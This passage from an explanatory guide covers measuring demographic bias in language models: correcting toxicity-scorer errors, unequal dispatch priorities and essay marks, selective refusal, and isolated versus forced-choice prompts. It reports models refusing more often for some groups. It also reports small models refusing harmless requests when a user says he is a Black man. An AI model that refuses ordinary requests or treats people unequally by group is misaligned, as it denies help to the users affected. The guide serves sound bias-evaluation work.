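To use the correction, an evaluator needs people to label a sample of the model's continuations about each group, including texts that the scorer didn't flag. Error rates from a different sample may not apply to these texts. For example, BOLD's check against human labels implies a false positive rate of about 11%, but it used a sample of 152 texts whose scores covered the whole range. For a flag rate of 0.5%, the correction then gives (0.5 − 11) ÷ (67 − 11) = −19%, which is impossible.

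Correcting every group's rate with the same error rates can widen a false gap. If the evaluator uses the average of the two false positive rates in the table, 6%, for both groups, the corrected rates are −0.1% and 10.1%, and the false gap grows from 7.6 points to 10.3. Yeste and Rosso found the same problem in real data. Their classifier's error rates differed between manifestos and news, and corrections with shared rates made the differences up to 3.9 times too large. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to exam questions, and in one subject a correction with shared rates made the worse model look better.

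Measuring the rates separately takes many labels. If people label 500 continuations about Group B, only about 25 will be biased, too few to measure the true positive rate well. The false positive rate would be measured on the other 475, but it could still easily be wrong by 2.7 points. The true share of biased continuations is 5%, but a measured false positive rate of 7.3% would give a corrected figure of 8.5%, and a measured rate of 12.7% would give 1.2%.

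Edwards and colleagues' example shows how uncertain a corrected rate can be. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the study that measured the test's errors included only 32 uninfected people. The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close. Fiedler recommends checking the difference between them for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

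A simpler correction uses subtraction instead of division. If the scorer flags 13.5% of a group's labelled sample and people judge 5% of it biased, the evaluator subtracts 8.5 percentage points from that group's overall flag rate. In Yeste and Rosso's study, a version of this method detected 86% of the significant differences between languages, compared with 49% for uncorrected counts. It needed about 600 labelled sentences per language before it began to outperform uncorrected counts on the clearest differences.

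### Equal toxicity and unequal treatment

Even if toxicity scores, corrected for the scorer's errors, show that a model is equally toxic about every group, the model may still give one group worse advice, as in the earlier example of the two data engineers, or make worse decisions about that group's members.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had 11 models assign priorities to emergency calls in 15 pairs of scenarios that varied race, gender or religious appearance. In six pairs, every model gave both versions nearly the same priority. In the other nine, some models' priorities differed between versions by more than half a level on a five-level scale. The differences were concentrated in calls with no signs of a threat. A toxicity scorer would miss these differences because it rates how offensive text is, and a priority code contains no offensive language.

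Comparing prompts that differ only in the group they name can also miss unequal treatment based on how people write. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that when a model marking essays correctly inferred students' first-language background, it made larger errors for non-native English writers than for native ones. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) found that adding grammatical errors to prompts made models' answers follow gender stereotypes more often.

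Score parity can cover some of these cases if the evaluator chooses a different score, because the weakness comes from measuring only toxicity, not from comparing groups. Sicilia and Alikhani give the example of scoring whether a dialogue gets a person's gender wrong. The score could also be an expert's rating of the advice.

Equal scores aren't necessarily fair, though. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that people tend to remember information that confirms what they already believe, so equally negative texts may do more harm to a group that people already stereotype.

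### Selective refusal

A model can also treat groups unequally by refusing to write about some of them. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted 800 requests for harmful text to 41 groups. One request was for an essay on why members of a group shouldn't have important roles in tech firms. They sent the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and sorted the responses into compliance, refusal and partial refusal. In a partial refusal, the model writes the text but adds a disclaimer or an ethical warning.

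Across the models, refusal rates were highest for transgender people among genders, Mexicans among nationalities and Jewish people among religions. They were lowest for men and women, for Americans, Canadians and French people, and for Taoists. GPT-4o's responses, however, didn't differ significantly between gender groups. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

Because the requests were malicious, a refusal protected the group they targeted. A request for an insulting essay about French people was more likely to succeed than one about Mexicans. When requests are harmless, unequal refusals instead deny help to some people, as with the small models that refused more often when a user claimed to be a Black man.

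Refusals also complicate comparisons of toxicity. Suppose a model refuses 800 of 1,000 malicious requests about Mexicans and 200 of 1,000 about French people, and half of the texts it does write about each group are toxic. It produces 100 toxic texts about Mexicans and 400 about French people. If the evaluator counts refusals as harmless text, the toxicity rates are 10% and 40%. If the evaluator excludes refusals, both rates are 50%, and the model seems to treat the groups equally. Researchers therefore need to report refusal rates separately and explain how they scored refusals.

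### One group at a time or side by side

A model's measured bias can also depend on whether the prompt presents the groups separately or together. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models both ways. In one example, the isolated prompt asks whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and a separate prompt would ask about James. In the side-by-side version, the model has to choose between them. The prompts contain no information that would justify a preference.

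The gap is how much more often a model favoured one side than the other, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means equal treatment. On three of the five main tests of gender bias, the gap was rarely much above 0.1 when models considered each option alone. Forced choices between the options produced larger gaps on nearly every test. In scenarios where the chosen person gains an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of almost zero when it considered each option alone and 0.77 in a forced choice, where it chose the woman nearly nine times in ten. Most models also overwhelmingly attributed toxic statements to men, so the preferences didn't always work against the historically disadvantaged group.

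The difference between the two methods disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. Asking models to reason step by step usually made forced choices more lopsided. Llama's gap was 0.77 with that instruction and 0.24 without it. Some answers described the choice as random, but models often picked the same person again after the researchers swapped the order of the options.

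Marcuzzi and colleagues also let models decline to choose, and conclude that this only marginally affected the models' preferences. But they calculated the gap only from the answers in which a model did choose. In the scenarios about gaining an advantage, Llama declined 92% of the time and had a gap of 0.33 in the remaining 8%, so its gap over all answers was less than 0.03. Llama still showed a preference when it chose, but that preference would have affected far fewer people.

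Isolated and side-by-side tests can give opposite results for the same model without either being wrong. Suppose a model slightly prefers Mary to another candidate. When asked about each alone, it might recommend hiring both, which gives a gap of 0 and misses the preference. If it has to choose between them, it might pick Mary every time, which gives a gap of 1 and makes the preference look stronger than it is.

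The better test is the one that resembles how people will use the model. A program that ranks job applicants has to compare them, while a chatbot that advises one person at a time doesn't. Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend forced choices to researchers as a stress test and advise developers to have models assess people separately where possible.
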